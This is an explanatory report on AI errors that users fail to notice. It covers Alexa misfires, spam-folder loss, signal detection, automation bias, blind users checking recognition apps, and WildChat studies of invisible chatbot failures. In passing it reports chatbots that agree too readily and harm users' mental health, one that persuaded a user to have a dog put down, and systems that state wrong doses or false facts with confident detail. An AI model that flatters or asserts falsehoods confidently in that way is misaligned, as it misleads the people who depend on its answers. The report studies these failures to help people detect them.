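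The family found out when the employee called and told them to unplug their Alexa devices because someone was hacking them. He had noticed the problem but was wrong about its cause. Danielle's husband at first refused to believe that the man had received any recordings, until the man mentioned that they had been talking about hardwood floors. They unplugged the devices, and Danielle called Amazon repeatedly. She said an engineer then told her that the company's logs showed exactly what she had described.

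*You Call This Artificial “Intelligence”?*, part of a collection of AI failures compiled by the US research organisation MITRE, presents the case as one way users can unknowingly cause data spills. This description is odd because the two people were only talking to each other.

Amazon called such events "exceedingly rare" and said that customers talked to Alexa billions of times a month. Even if both statements are true, there can be more victims. With invented numbers, if each of the four misrecognitions happened independently once in 100 opportunities, the whole chain would occur once in 100 million, and a billion opportunities would produce ten unwanted messages. The chain is probably more likely than multiplying the separate rates suggests, because the same noisy room or accent can cause several misrecognitions in a row.

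### Expiry and the 30-day spam folder

Some errors are easy to correct for a while and then impossible. Suppose that a spam folder deletes messages after 30 days, and that the user has a 1 in 30 chance each day of finding a particular misfiled message. The chance that the folder deletes it unseen is

(29/30)^30 ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. This assumes that the chance is the same every day, that one day's result doesn't affect the next, and that nothing outside the folder, such as a phone call from the sender, prompts the user to look.

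If the chance of checking on a given day rises to 1 in 7, the share of messages deleted unseen falls to (6/7)^30, or about 1%. If the chance stays at 1 in 30 but the messages are kept for 60 days, the share falls to about 13%.

The calculation also assumes that all users have the same chance of opening the spam folder, so it probably underestimates the loss. Suppose instead that half of the users never open the folder and the other half have a 1 in 15 chance of opening it each day. The average is still 1 in 30, but now the folder deletes all of the first group's misfiled messages and about 13% of the second group's, or 56% overall, which is much more than a developer would estimate from the average alone.

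Many messages stop being useful well before they are deleted. If the job offer requires an answer within ten days, the applicant has a 29% chance of finding it in time, a 35% chance of finding it too late, and the same 36% chance of never finding it. The researchers who found long-unanswered messages in their own spam folders also found them too late. They could move the messages to the inbox, but the senders had already waited weeks for a reply.

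Household devices can have similar deadlines. MITRE mentions early smart thermostats that stopped working when the battery died, leaving houses very cold. This defeats the thermostat's purpose, even though a dead battery isn't a wrong prediction, and how quickly the house cools determines how long the owner has to fix it. An owner at home may notice the chill and change the battery, but one away on a winter holiday may return to a freezing house. Later versions had protections against the problem, so the outcome no longer depended on whether the owner was home.

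### Missing feedback and the errors that follow

A person who knows about an error may be able to limit its damage, but the developer has to remove the cause and may not learn of the error unless someone reports it.

In another of MITRE's cases, a woman put a $3 screen protector on her phone and discovered that anyone's fingerprint could then unlock it. This error is almost impossible to notice in daily use, because the phone still opens when its owner touches the sensor. She learns that something is wrong only if another person tries. If the sensor had refused her own finger instead, she would have noticed within minutes and probably complained the same day. Customers were advised to stop using fingerprint login until the vendor had fixed the code. Before that advice, owners who had the same problem but had never let anyone else touch the sensor had no reason to report it.

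The delay can be put into numbers:

expected errors before a fix = reports needed to prompt the fix ÷ chance that any one error leads to a report

Suppose a developer investigates after 20 reports. If one error in 100 leads to a report, about 2,000 errors will occur first, or 200,000 if only one in 10,000 does. This calculation ignores the time spent on the repair and assumes that the developer learns of the fault only through reports. Facebook's engineers noticed the surge in their own data, but they still took about five months to fix the fault.

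Amazon's letter shows how little a count of complaints can reveal. The senators had asked how many complaints the company had received about an Echo misinterpreting any command, but Amazon said only that it knew of fewer than ten about Alexa mistaking a conversation for a request to send a message. In Portland, Danielle was able to complain to Amazon only because the recipient had listened to the audio, recognised that it was private and called. If he had ignored the recording or been too embarrassed to mention it, Amazon's count would not have included the event.

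Reason argued that organisations need reports of near misses as well as accidents, because otherwise they can't find the situations that repeatedly provoke mistakes. If an Echo activates by accident, asks "To whom?" and gets no usable answer, that is a near miss. A family is unlikely to report it, but it may be recorded in the same logs that Amazon's engineer checked after Danielle called. The developer may therefore already have evidence of errors like this but no reason to look at it.

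### Design choices behind workplace incidents

A latent condition can be as simple as a decision to make a system fast rather than easy to question. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) examines how often such choices contribute to AI failures at work.

The researchers took 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database, up to November 2025, and used a language model to identify 286 that had happened at work. They also asked 202 workers and 197 developers what an AI system should be like when it performs particular job tasks, such as drafting a legal document. Participants rated 12 pairs of opposite traits, including "imaginative" or "practical" and "fast" or "explainable". The researchers could match these tasks to 214 of the incidents.

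For each task in an incident, the language model then used the news coverage to judge whether the AI showed the opposite of the trait that workers preferred, and whether the incident would have happened anyway. If the AI showed the opposite trait and the incident would not have happened otherwise, the researchers attributed the incident to "misalignment" between the system and the workers' needs. They attributed 179 of the 214 incidents (83.6%) to misalignment. Of the tasks that went wrong in this way, 58.8% involved a system that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise".

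The 83.6% is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly everyone wants a work tool to be precise, and a system that gives a wrong answer is almost by definition imprecise. Similarly, in law, the study describes systems that invented court cases as too "imaginative", which renames the error without showing that a choice between imaginative and practical design caused it. The researchers also acknowledge that their method can't establish causation as a controlled experiment could. Two of them checked the model's answers for 100 incidents and largely agreed with them, but they could already see those answers, which tends to raise agreement.

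The study also concludes that developers may have been responsible for about 74% of the misaligned tasks, because the surveyed developers preferred the trait that workers did not want. However, the paper's counts (293 of 378) give 77.5%. Both figures use the general preferences of a group of US developers as a proxy for the preferences of the people who built the systems.

In one of the incidents, Amazon's Flex programme, which pays drivers to deliver parcels in their own cars, used software to decide which drivers to dismiss, mainly from data on punctuality. The software penalised drivers for traffic and bad weather, and people rarely reviewed its decisions. A single unfair mark for lateness might do little harm, but a driver can lose the work if uncorrected marks accumulate. Human resources workers in the survey wanted systems for this type of task to be explainable and open to challenge.

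The study's percentages don't apply to consumer products. It left out incidents outside work and surveyed people who knew the tasks well, whereas someone asking a chatbot a tax question may not know what a good answer requires. The traits that cause harm may also differ. Excessive politeness played a part in only 0.4% of the misaligned tasks, yet De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues point to severe mental health harm from chatbots that agree too readily. They suggest that such failures may take time to surface or may not seem newsworthy. In consumer products too, a design decision can probably look minor to the people who make it and become serious only in a situation they didn't consider.

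### Who bears the harm

AI errors often harm someone other than the user. The Flex drivers did not operate the software that dismissed them, and a friend whose message goes to a spam folder did not choose the recipient's filter.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined who was harmed in 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Two of the researchers coded every incident by hand. Most incidents harmed people who had not directly or intentionally interacted with the system, whether individuals, whole communities or society at large.

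Many of these incidents were not errors, so the overall result does not prove that hidden errors mostly hurt bystanders. The most common failure in the collection was malicious use, with 198 cases, largely deepfakes that people made to impersonate, defraud or humiliate someone. In these cases, the software did what its user wanted. Hallucination accounted for 56 cases and was the failure most often associated with harm to people who interacted with the system. For the errors this section covers, the user is therefore a much more likely victim than the overall result suggests.

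Older forms of AI may also differ in whom they harm. Li and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by the *Quiet Path* team of 639 AI incident reports, in which the vast majority of incidents harmed the person using the system.

An error that spreads can involve both users and bystanders in the same incident. In several cases, lawyers or others submitted AI-generated falsehoods to a court. Li and colleagues coded both the hallucination and the user's failure to check it, and judged that the harm required both. A client or an opposing party could then suffer from an error that the user could have caught.

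Some of the coding rules also affect the totals. If a report didn't establish whether anyone was harmed, the researchers assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the advice had been wrong. They recorded at most two harms per incident and chose the most severe, judging severity partly by how many people each harm affected. This favours harms to large groups over harms to a single user.

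### Hidden errors that do no harm

Many unnoticed errors cause no harm. A filter misfiles a newsletter that the recipient would have deleted unread, or a navigation app adds four minutes to a trip but the driver still arrives early. An Echo activates by mistake, Amazon's servers find no wake word in the audio, and the stream ends. This fits Reason's model, in which a hole in one layer is usually harmless while the other layers hold.

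Collections of incidents can't show how common these errors are, because people generally report an event only if it causes harm, or at least alarm. A collection would list the same ten harmful incidents with a product whether there had been 1,000 unnoticed errors, of which one in 100 did harm, or 10 million, of which one in a million did.

Incident databases can also miss much of the harm. Both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, and one requires the event to be sudden, but harm that builds up through repetition seldom has a specific date. Facebook's ranking fault has an entry in the AI Incident Database because engineers wrote an internal report and a journalist obtained it, but no entry exists for a feed that has hidden one friend's posts for three years without the user noticing.

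To find out what share of hidden errors cause harm, a developer would need to take a random sample, as Microsoft did in its Hotmail poll, and then trace what happened after each wrong output. Tracing is harder than sampling because it means asking people about consequences they may never have connected with the product.

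## Why people miss errors that are in plain view

A user can miss an error even when everything needed to notice it is on the screen. Signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime work on radar, describes how this happens. A radar operator had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft or noise. Someone reading AI summaries has to decide whether an odd phrase is a mistake or just an odd phrase. Each summary leads to one of four results:

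| | The reader suspects an error | The reader suspects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The summary is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| The summary is right | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of wrong summaries the reader suspects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good summaries the reader suspects.

Suppose that 2 out of 100 summaries are wrong, and that a reader catches 70% of the wrong ones but also suspects 10% of the good ones. On average, this gives:

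hits = 2 × 0.7 = 1.4

false alarms = 98 × 0.1 = 9.8

share of suspicions that are right = 1.4 ÷ (1.4 + 9.8) = 12.5%

The reader suspects about 11 of the 100 summaries, and seven out of eight of those suspicions are false alarms. Good summaries outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct suspicions. If 20 of the summaries were wrong, the same reader would suspect 22, and 64% of those suspicions would be correct.

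### Sensitivity and the threshold for suspicion

*Sensitivity* is how well the reader can tell wrong summaries from good ones. The *threshold* is how odd a summary has to look before the reader suspects it. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the reader above, d′ is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8. Someone who can't tell the difference at all suspects good and wrong summaries equally often and has a d′ of 0.

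The table shows what happens if this reader's threshold changes while d′ stays at 1.8.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught, out of 2 | False alarms, out of 98 | Suspicions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 1% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Medium | 70% | 10% | 1.4 | 9.8 | 12.5% |
| Low | 90% | 30% | 1.8 | 29.4 | 6% |

A more suspicious reader catches more errors but wastes much more time on good summaries. A general warning that AI makes mistakes may only lower the reader's threshold for suspecting an error. To catch more errors without raising more false alarms, the reader needs to be better at telling faulty summaries from good ones, which takes knowledge of the subject or something better to compare the summary with.

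### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the error rate, h the chance that a check finds an error, L the loss that finding it prevents, and C the cost of the check.

expected cost without a check = p × L

expected cost with a check = C + p × (1 − h) × L

The second is smaller than the first when

p × h × L > C

so checking pays when the error rate times the hit rate times the loss exceeds the cost of a check.

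If the error rate is 2% and a two-minute check catches 70% of errors, checking saves time overall only if an error would waste more than 143 minutes of the reader's time. If it would waste only half an hour, the two-minute check saves 25 seconds on average, so skipping it is reasonable. False alarms raise this threshold further, to about 178 minutes if the reader spends five minutes on each one.

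A quick glance can help the reader decide which summaries to check more carefully. For the medium-threshold reader, a summary that looks suspicious has a 12.5% chance of being wrong, and one that looks fine has about a 0.7% chance. Suppose that reading the original takes two minutes and always reveals the error. Checking a suspicious summary is then worthwhile if a missed error would waste more than 16 minutes, while checking one that looks fine is worthwhile only if a missed error would waste more than about five hours.

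The rule is hard to apply because people rarely know the error rate. Those who never check will probably underestimate it, since they learn only of errors that cause obvious trouble. The rule also accounts for only one person's interests. If an employee saves two minutes by forwarding a wrong summary without checking it, a colleague may lose an afternoon as a result.

### Attention on something else

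People can look straight at something and not notice it because they are concentrating on something else. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*. In a 1999 experiment, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count the passes in a basketball video, and about half didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Similarly, a traveller who opens a flight card to find the departure time may overlook an impossible flight duration right next to it.

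What people look for also affects which errors they find. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2024) had 48 online workers record short phrases. Google's software transcribed each phrase, and a synthetic voice read the result back once. Participants marked where they heard mistakes. They located 62% of the words the software had dropped and 49% of those it had replaced, but only 2% of those it had added.

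In one example, "I do recommend your book" came back as "I really do command your book group". People may listen for the words they said, which could explain the 2%. They have a reason to notice that "recommend" is missing, but not that "really" was added.

A second task leaves less attention for the output. Nowrin and Vertanen point out that their participants were probably in quiet places, whereas people also use voice assistants while driving or exercising. A driver merging onto a motorway while a dictated message plays back would probably catch fewer mistakes than the participants did.

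### Rare errors and plausible ones

The rarer errors are, the more evidence a sensible person needs before suspecting one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and the error rate is p, people should suspect an error only when the evidence is more than (1 − p) ÷ p times as likely with an error as without one. That ratio is 1 to 1 at an error rate of 50%, but 49 to 1 at 2%. People who have had good experiences with a product therefore have a reason to require more evidence, and they will miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

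Users may still be better off overall with a more accurate product, even if they catch a smaller share of its errors. If errors fall from 20 in 100 answers to 2 in 100, and the share users catch falls from 70% to 30%, they miss 1.4 errors per 100 answers instead of 6. The danger is that users keep the same threshold for suspecting an error when the stakes change. After hundreds of correct answers about soup tins and T-shirts, someone may be just as relaxed about a medicine label, where a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm.

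Errors are also harder to notice when they fit their surroundings. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) cites earlier research on how blind people recognise mistakes in automatic image descriptions. An accordion in a description of a kitchen, for example, is easy to recognise as a mistake because it seems out of place.

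Language models tend to make less conspicuous mistakes. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports wrong addresses, cooking times and medicine doses in the answers of an app that describes photos for blind and low-vision people. An answer of "200 mg" sounds plausible even if the label says 100 mg. When the text in a photo was unreadable, the app still tried to answer and sounded confident. The paper also cites evidence that users treat long, specific, human-sounding answers as trustworthy.

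### Complacency and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system over other evidence, or to miss what it fails to report. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka distinguish two kinds of error it causes. In an *omission error*, the person misses a problem that the system doesn't report. For example, a writer leaves "form" in place of "from" because the spelling checker didn't underline it. In a *commission error*, the person follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it, such as when a writer changes a correctly spelled surname because the checker underlined it.

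In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students performed a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that monitored the gauges, and others had to watch the gauges themselves. The aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, while the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded to it only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

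In another experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine made a commission error by shutting it off. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would respond to such an alert by reducing the engine's power to idle rather than shutting it down. People's accounts of how they would check a system may therefore be a poor guide to what they do.

Other results conflict. Two aviation studies found more commission errors than omission errors, while a third found omission errors in 55% of cases and no commission errors. In one study, training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, yet training for student pilots did reduce omission errors. Teams in one study were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had missed. In another study, making people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias.

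*Complacency* means monitoring a system too little because it seems reliable. In a 2001 study, pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with an automated alerting system than when they monitored the engines themselves. Complacency occurs most often when people are also doing manual work. It falls sharply if the system's reliability varies, but practice doesn't remove it. Some researchers treat complacency and automation bias as two forms of the same problem, since both involve too little attention to other evidence.

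A miss alone doesn't prove that someone was complacent, because the check may not have been worth making. In the 1999 experiment, the students could check the aid by looking at gauges that were in view and always right, so "bias" seems a fair description. Someone who trusts a summary of a 40-page document would need much longer to check it. To call this person biased, a researcher would need to show that the likely loss from an error was large enough to justify reading the document.

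### Checking speech by ear

People depend on visual cues as a means of comparison when they check speech recognition. Without those cues, they overlook more than half of the errors, according to a finding cited in the 2024 study *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*. The study's source is *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio* (Hong, Vaing and colleagues, 2020), which follows up *Identifying speech input errors through audio-only interaction* (Hong and Findlater, 2018).

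The 2018 paper reports four studies. In the first, a laboratory study, sighted participants listened to a synthetic voice reading back recognised text and missed over 50% of the errors. The other three studies ran online. Pauses between words helped people find errors, and a fast speech rate of 300 words per minute made them harder to find. Playing the text again made no difference.

Hong and colleagues expected blind people to find more dictation errors by ear than sighted people, because blind people use synthetic speech every day and generally understand it better. They asked 12 blind and 12 sighted participants to dictate messages on a phone and listen for errors. In messages of one or two sentences, the blind participants found 42% of the errors and the sighted participants 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the blind participants were 50 years old on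 average and the sighted ones 22, and this age gap might have hidden an advantage from experience with synthetic speech.

Errors were harder to notice in longer messages. When participants answered open questions, their messages averaged 53 words instead of 23, and the two groups together found only 25% of the errors. With a longer message, listeners have to remember more of what they said while the voice keeps talking. The researchers call this comparison exploratory because there were only three open questions and they always came in the same part of the session.

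Some of the errors were inaudible, such as homophones and differences in spacing ("prototype" and "proto type"), so not every miss was a lapse of attention. Other errors could be heard, such as "Cara" for "Carol", although those names are similar enough to confuse.

Before the dictation task, all but one of the participants who had reviewed dictated text said that finding the errors wasn't hard. The exception was a blind participant who mentioned homophones. People who review text only by ear may never learn about the errors they miss, which would explain why the task seems easy.

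Nowrin and Vertanen obtained a similar overall result with sighted online workers, who located 49% of the errors. However, their experiment didn't confirm an earlier finding that slower speech helps. Participants correctly judged whether a phrase contained an error 80% of the time at normal speed and 76% of the time when the voice always spoke slowly, which was not a significant difference. But Hong and Findlater's slow rate was 100 words per minute, while Nowrin and Vertanen used 140 to save time.

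People made correct judgements 85% of the time when the voice slowed only for words the recogniser had low confidence in. This was significantly better than always slowing the voice, but not significantly better than normal speed. The method doesn't flag a wrong word if the software has high confidence in it, because the voice reads that word at normal speed.

All three studies used speech recognisers from several years ago. In the 2020 study, the software got about 4% of words wrong in short messages. A better recogniser would leave fewer errors, but the remaining ones could be harder to hear if they were mostly names and homophones. The old detection rates therefore can't show what share of errors people would catch with a current product.

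### Identifying objects without sight

The study of object recognition tested 12 blind and low-vision people aged 32 to 70 in their own homes. Three were totally blind, five could perceive light, and four were legally blind. They used URCam, an iPhone app that the researchers had trained to recognise 15 groceries, including Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, two flavours of sparkling water, and jars of dill and oregano. Participants picked up an object, photographed it and heard the app's label. They then said whether the label was right and how certain they were. After all 15 objects, they repeated the task in a different order.

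The app was right 76% of the time. Participants caught an average of 49% of its errors, though individual results varied widely. They seldom rejected a correct label, so when they said a label was wrong, they were right about 79% of the time. The average counts give a false-alarm rate of about 4% and a d′ of roughly 1.8. The invented reader of summaries had about the same d′ but a 70% hit rate, which means the app's users needed stronger evidence before they called something an error.

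That 79% is high largely because the app failed often. If the app had been wrong 2% of the time and participants had kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, only about 21% of their suspicions would have been right.

Participants compared the app's labels with what they could feel and hear, and those with some remaining vision could also use it. One could easily tell a can of diced tomatoes from a carton of chicken broth because the broth was more liquid, but two cans of the same shape and weight could not be told apart this way. Another participant discovered a mistake only on reaching the second can of sparkling water, because the app had called both apricot.

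When the app's confidence was too low, it returned "Don't know" and participants took another photo. In more than half of the 216 cases, they rotated the object to show a different side. They also moved the camera, put the object somewhere else or changed their grip. None were experts in machine learning, but they had a good practical sense of what could improve a photo. These strategies helped them when the app returned "Don't know", but a confident wrong label gave them no prompt to try again.

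Participants were certain or very certain in 84% of the cases where they accepted a wrong label, almost as often as when they accepted a correct one (90%), so their confidence was a poor guide to missed errors. Eight of the 12 also disagreed that errors were difficult to identify. In the second round, participants decided faster (4.2 seconds per decision instead of 6.8) but caught no more errors. One repetition in a single session is too little to show what people might learn over months.

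In interviews, several participants said they never verified the results from the apps they normally used. For some tasks, this could be sensible under the checking rule. Opening the wrong flavour of sparkling water does little harm, and finding a sighted person to read the can may be more trouble than the mistake. Participants said they cared more about expiry dates, money and important documents.

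### Newer models and missing comparisons

URCam used a small image classifier that could name only 15 products. Current apps use multimodal language models, which can describe a whole photo and answer questions about it. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues built such an app with OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked 20 blind and low-vision people to use it for two weeks. The app's initial descriptions had an average accuracy of 2.9 out of 3, but it got 122 of 549 answerable follow-up questions (22.2%) wrong or partly wrong. The error rate was 34.6% for questions about text and graphics.

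Participants nevertheless gave the app an average trust rating of 3.76 out of 5. Good initial descriptions may have made the later answers seem more reliable than they were, although the study doesn't test this. The trust rating doesn't measure how many errors participants noticed, since someone can notice a mistake and still find the app useful. All 20 participants were experienced with such apps, so the results may not apply to beginners.

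Two cases from the study show how a second source of information can expose an error. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it. The app said none was visible, but a friend nearby saw the mould. Another participant asked how to change a printer cartridge and challenged the app's false claim that the printer had braille markings. A blind person could check for braille by touch, but would need someone sighted to check the cheese for mould.

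*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) still describes errors in AI image descriptions as hard to detect without visual access. It argues that overreliance results from systems that don't support accessible error detection, and shouldn't count as a failure of the user's judgement. This argument seems right when the user has nothing to compare the description with, but it is less convincing for the apricot cans, where the app gave two different objects the same label and an attentive user could notice the contradiction.

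Chen and colleagues tested what happens when users can compare AI descriptions. Fifteen blind and low-vision participants had up to four minutes per image to point out unreliable claims in AI descriptions of nine deliberately difficult images. They received one description for some images and nine for others, three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a third condition, software combined the nine descriptions and summarised where they agreed and disagreed.

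| | One description | Nine descriptions | Combined descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Incorrect claims rightly flagged, in total | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims rightly flagged, in total | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Reliable claims wrongly flagged, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

When participants had a single description of an image, they flagged an incorrect claim only seven times in 45 trials, even though the researchers had told them to look for unreliable information. Accepting a false description is close to a commission error, except that these participants had no contrary evidence. They suspected more than half of the claims they flagged because the description lacked detail, and a few because the wording sounded uncertain. Listeners would get neither clue from a false description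 that is detailed and confidently worded.

With several descriptions, participants relied almost entirely on contradictions between them. Part of the increase could have come from participants being more suspicious overall, since their reliability ratings also fell. But false alarms didn't rise in proportion. Excluding matters of opinion and irrelevant comments, 78% of the flags were correct with one description and 88% with the combined version. This suggests that the contradictions also helped participants tell unreliable claims from reliable ones.

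The figures can't give a hit rate, however, because nine descriptions contain more claims than one description does, and so more errors to find. If all three models make the same error, their agreement can falsely reassure the user, as the matching answers did in the twins search.

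## How many errors go unnoticed in real use

Laboratory studies can measure the share of errors people notice because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. Nobody has that information when people use chatbots and agents at home or at work, so researchers have analysed saved conversations, collected complaints, asked users what they remember, and tested the products themselves.

### 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT

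WildChat is a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access in return for letting the collectors publish their conversations without identifying details. For *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, Christopher Potts and Moritz Sudhof randomly sampled 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, leaving out immediate refusals and those marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. AI annotators found a failure in 62,557 of the sampled conversations.

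| Label | What it means | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible | The user didn't catch the failure or react to it | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible | The user corrected the chatbot, complained or repeated the request | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | The user reacted to some problems but not others | 5,557 | 9% |

The study sorts the invisible failures into eight patterns, and a conversation can show several. The three commonest each outnumber all the visible failures:

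- In a *walkaway*, the conversation ends without meeting the user's goal, and the user doesn't complain.
- In a *silent mismatch*, the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant. Glassman's search for twin rates would fit here.
- In a *confidence trap*, the chatbot states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. The false answer often includes precise details and real-sounding sources.

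The failure label covers off-target and inadequate answers as well as false ones, so 63% is not the rate at which ChatGPT got facts wrong.

### How the AI annotators chose the labels

Potts and Sudhof began by reading conversations themselves, but checking a single one thoroughly could take extensive research. Users asked for help with complex code, switched between languages and assumed a deep knowledge of pop culture. The researchers therefore used language models to check the conversations in two stages.

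In the first stage, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each read the conversation and marked which of 63 signals it contained. Fifty signals concerned the chatbot, such as a factual error or a contradiction, and 13 concerned the user, such as a correction or a sign of frustration. In the second stage, Opus 4.6 labeled the whole sample without seeing the conversations, using a short report of each one's signals that included where the models disagreed. To test the method, the researchers compared Opus 4.6's labels with GPT-5.4's on 10,000 conversations.

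| What the annotators read before choosing a label | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The signal report | 94% | 0.84 |
| The conversation | 86% | 0.62 |
| Both | 91% | 0.77 |

The study concludes that the annotators disagreed on only 6% of cases when they read just the report. However, the 94% is an average over four yes-or-no questions: whether the conversation contains an invisible failure, a visible one, a mixed one or none. Each conversation gets one label, so two annotators who choose different labels disagree on two of the four questions. They disagreed on 9%, 4%, 4% and 7% of conversations respectively, which gives

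(9 + 4 + 4 + 7) ÷ 2 = 12

This means they gave different labels to about 12% of conversations. By the same calculation, they gave different labels to more than a quarter when they read only the conversations.

A more serious problem is that both annotators worked from the same report. If the report wrongly lists a factual error, they will probably agree on the same wrong label. High agreement in the second stage therefore shows that the annotators interpret a report in similar ways. The models were much less consistent about the signals, with a kappa of 0.49 for whether an answer contained a factual error. Human experts would have to check a sample of the answers to find out whether the labels are right.

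An earlier version of the paper, which labelled the conversations differently, found almost the same invisible share, 78%. But in that version the most common pattern was "drift", in which the conversation moves away from the user's goal, and walkaways were described as not especially common. The labelling method therefore seems to affect the ranking of the patterns more than the overall share.

Both researchers work at Bigspin AI, and Potts is also at Stanford University. The company analyses real conversations to find failures of this kind, according to TWiT's *Can Your AI Be Failing Silently?*, a write-up of a show on which Potts appeared. Bigspin therefore benefits if people believe that such failures are common. The researchers have published their code and data, so others can check the result.

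### Users who noticed and said nothing

A chatbot user can show a reaction only by writing another message. In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user wrote just one message, so almost any failure there counts as invisible. When Potts and Sudhof included only conversations with several turns, the share of failures that were invisible fell from 79% to 50%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the single-message conversations contribute. The visible and mixed failures add up to 13,189. If nearly all of them happened in longer conversations, where they made up half of the failures, then

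failures in longer conversations = 13,189 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 26,400

failures in single-message conversations = 62,557 − 26,400 ≈ 36,200

About 73% of the 49,368 invisible failures would then come from conversations in which the user never wrote again. The study counts all of these failures as invisible, though users may have noticed some of them. Some users presumably believed a wrong answer, while others may have seen at once that it was useless and closed the tab or rephrased the question in a new conversation.

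Even in longer conversations, the invisible share isn't the share of errors that users missed, because people don't always mention a mistake they have seen:

share with a reaction = share caught × chance that a user who catches an error reacts

Suppose users react to half of all errors. They noticed 62.5% of the errors if they react to 80% of those they notice, and all of them if they react to only half of those they notice. The conversations alone can't show which is closer to the truth.

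Other failures may be missing from the count. The annotators had to infer what users wanted from the conversation, and users often don't say. Someone who asks for a poem for a retiring colleague may find the result slightly too jokey and decide not to use it, although nothing in the conversation looks wrong. Annotators can also count a good enough answer as a failure. A user who asked for a full meal plan but only needed an idea for dinner has no reason to reply once they have one, and an annotator could mistake the conversation for a walkaway.

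### The same prompts on newer models

The WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. To see whether the results still held, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-message conversations from their sample and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answer the same prompts. The original answers failed 41.7% of the time, and the newer models' answers failed less than 10% of the time. Most of the newer models' failures were still invisible.

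The drop in failures is the more informative result. For the earlier version of the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed about 1,000 failed conversations and predicted that 94% of the problems would probably or definitely persist with a much more capable model. The rerun used different conversations, so it doesn't test each prediction, but failures fell by more than three quarters, which suggests the predictions were far too pessimistic.

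The continued invisibility of the errors is hardly a finding, because no user saw the new answers and none of these conversations had a second message in which a reaction could appear. The study lists three other limits: it covers only single-message conversations, it uses the models directly rather than through products such as ChatGPT, and people may now write different prompts.

The new failure rates may also be too low. Potts and Sudhof think their annotation succeeded partly because the annotators were much more capable than the models in WildChat. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have no such advantage when they check their own answers. If a model gives a wrong answer because it learned something false, it may well mark that answer as correct.

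### Skilled users and beginners

Some users are much more likely than others to object when a chatbot goes wrong. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) sampled 1,000 English-language conversations from each month between May 2023 and July 2025 in a larger release of WildChat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how skilfully the user worked with the AI in each one. The researchers then excluded two unusual groups, one built on a viral template for writing image prompts and the other apparently from an automated agent in a gaming chat, which left 20,969 conversations.

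| | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Failures that were invisible | 85.6% | 22.1% |
| Failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
| Average task complexity, out of 5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The most fluent users attempt harder tasks, and many more of their conversations contained failures (64 out of 100, compared with 24 for the least fluent). The failures were all invisible in 22.1% of those 64 conversations and 85.6% of those 24, or about 14 and 21 conversations respectively. The most fluent users also had about 12 mixed conversations, in which they reacted to one problem but not to another, while the least fluent had fewer than one. In total, the most fluent users had about 26 conversations with a failure they didn't remark on, and the least fluent had about 21.

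The link between fluency and visible failures is also partly built into the definitions. A failure is visible if the user responds to it, for example by correcting the chatbot. Users are rated as more fluent if they refine and question the output, and less fluent if they accept it passively. Potts and Sudhof still found a significant link after adjusting for conversation length and task complexity, but that doesn't remove the overlap between the definitions. An independent test of each user's skill would be more convincing.

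The subject of the conversation probably matters too. The earlier version of *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* compared the ten most common subject areas and found that visible failures were strongly over-represented only in software development. Programmers can test code by running it, but people asking for general knowledge often have no comparable test.

### Reports of failures by AI agents

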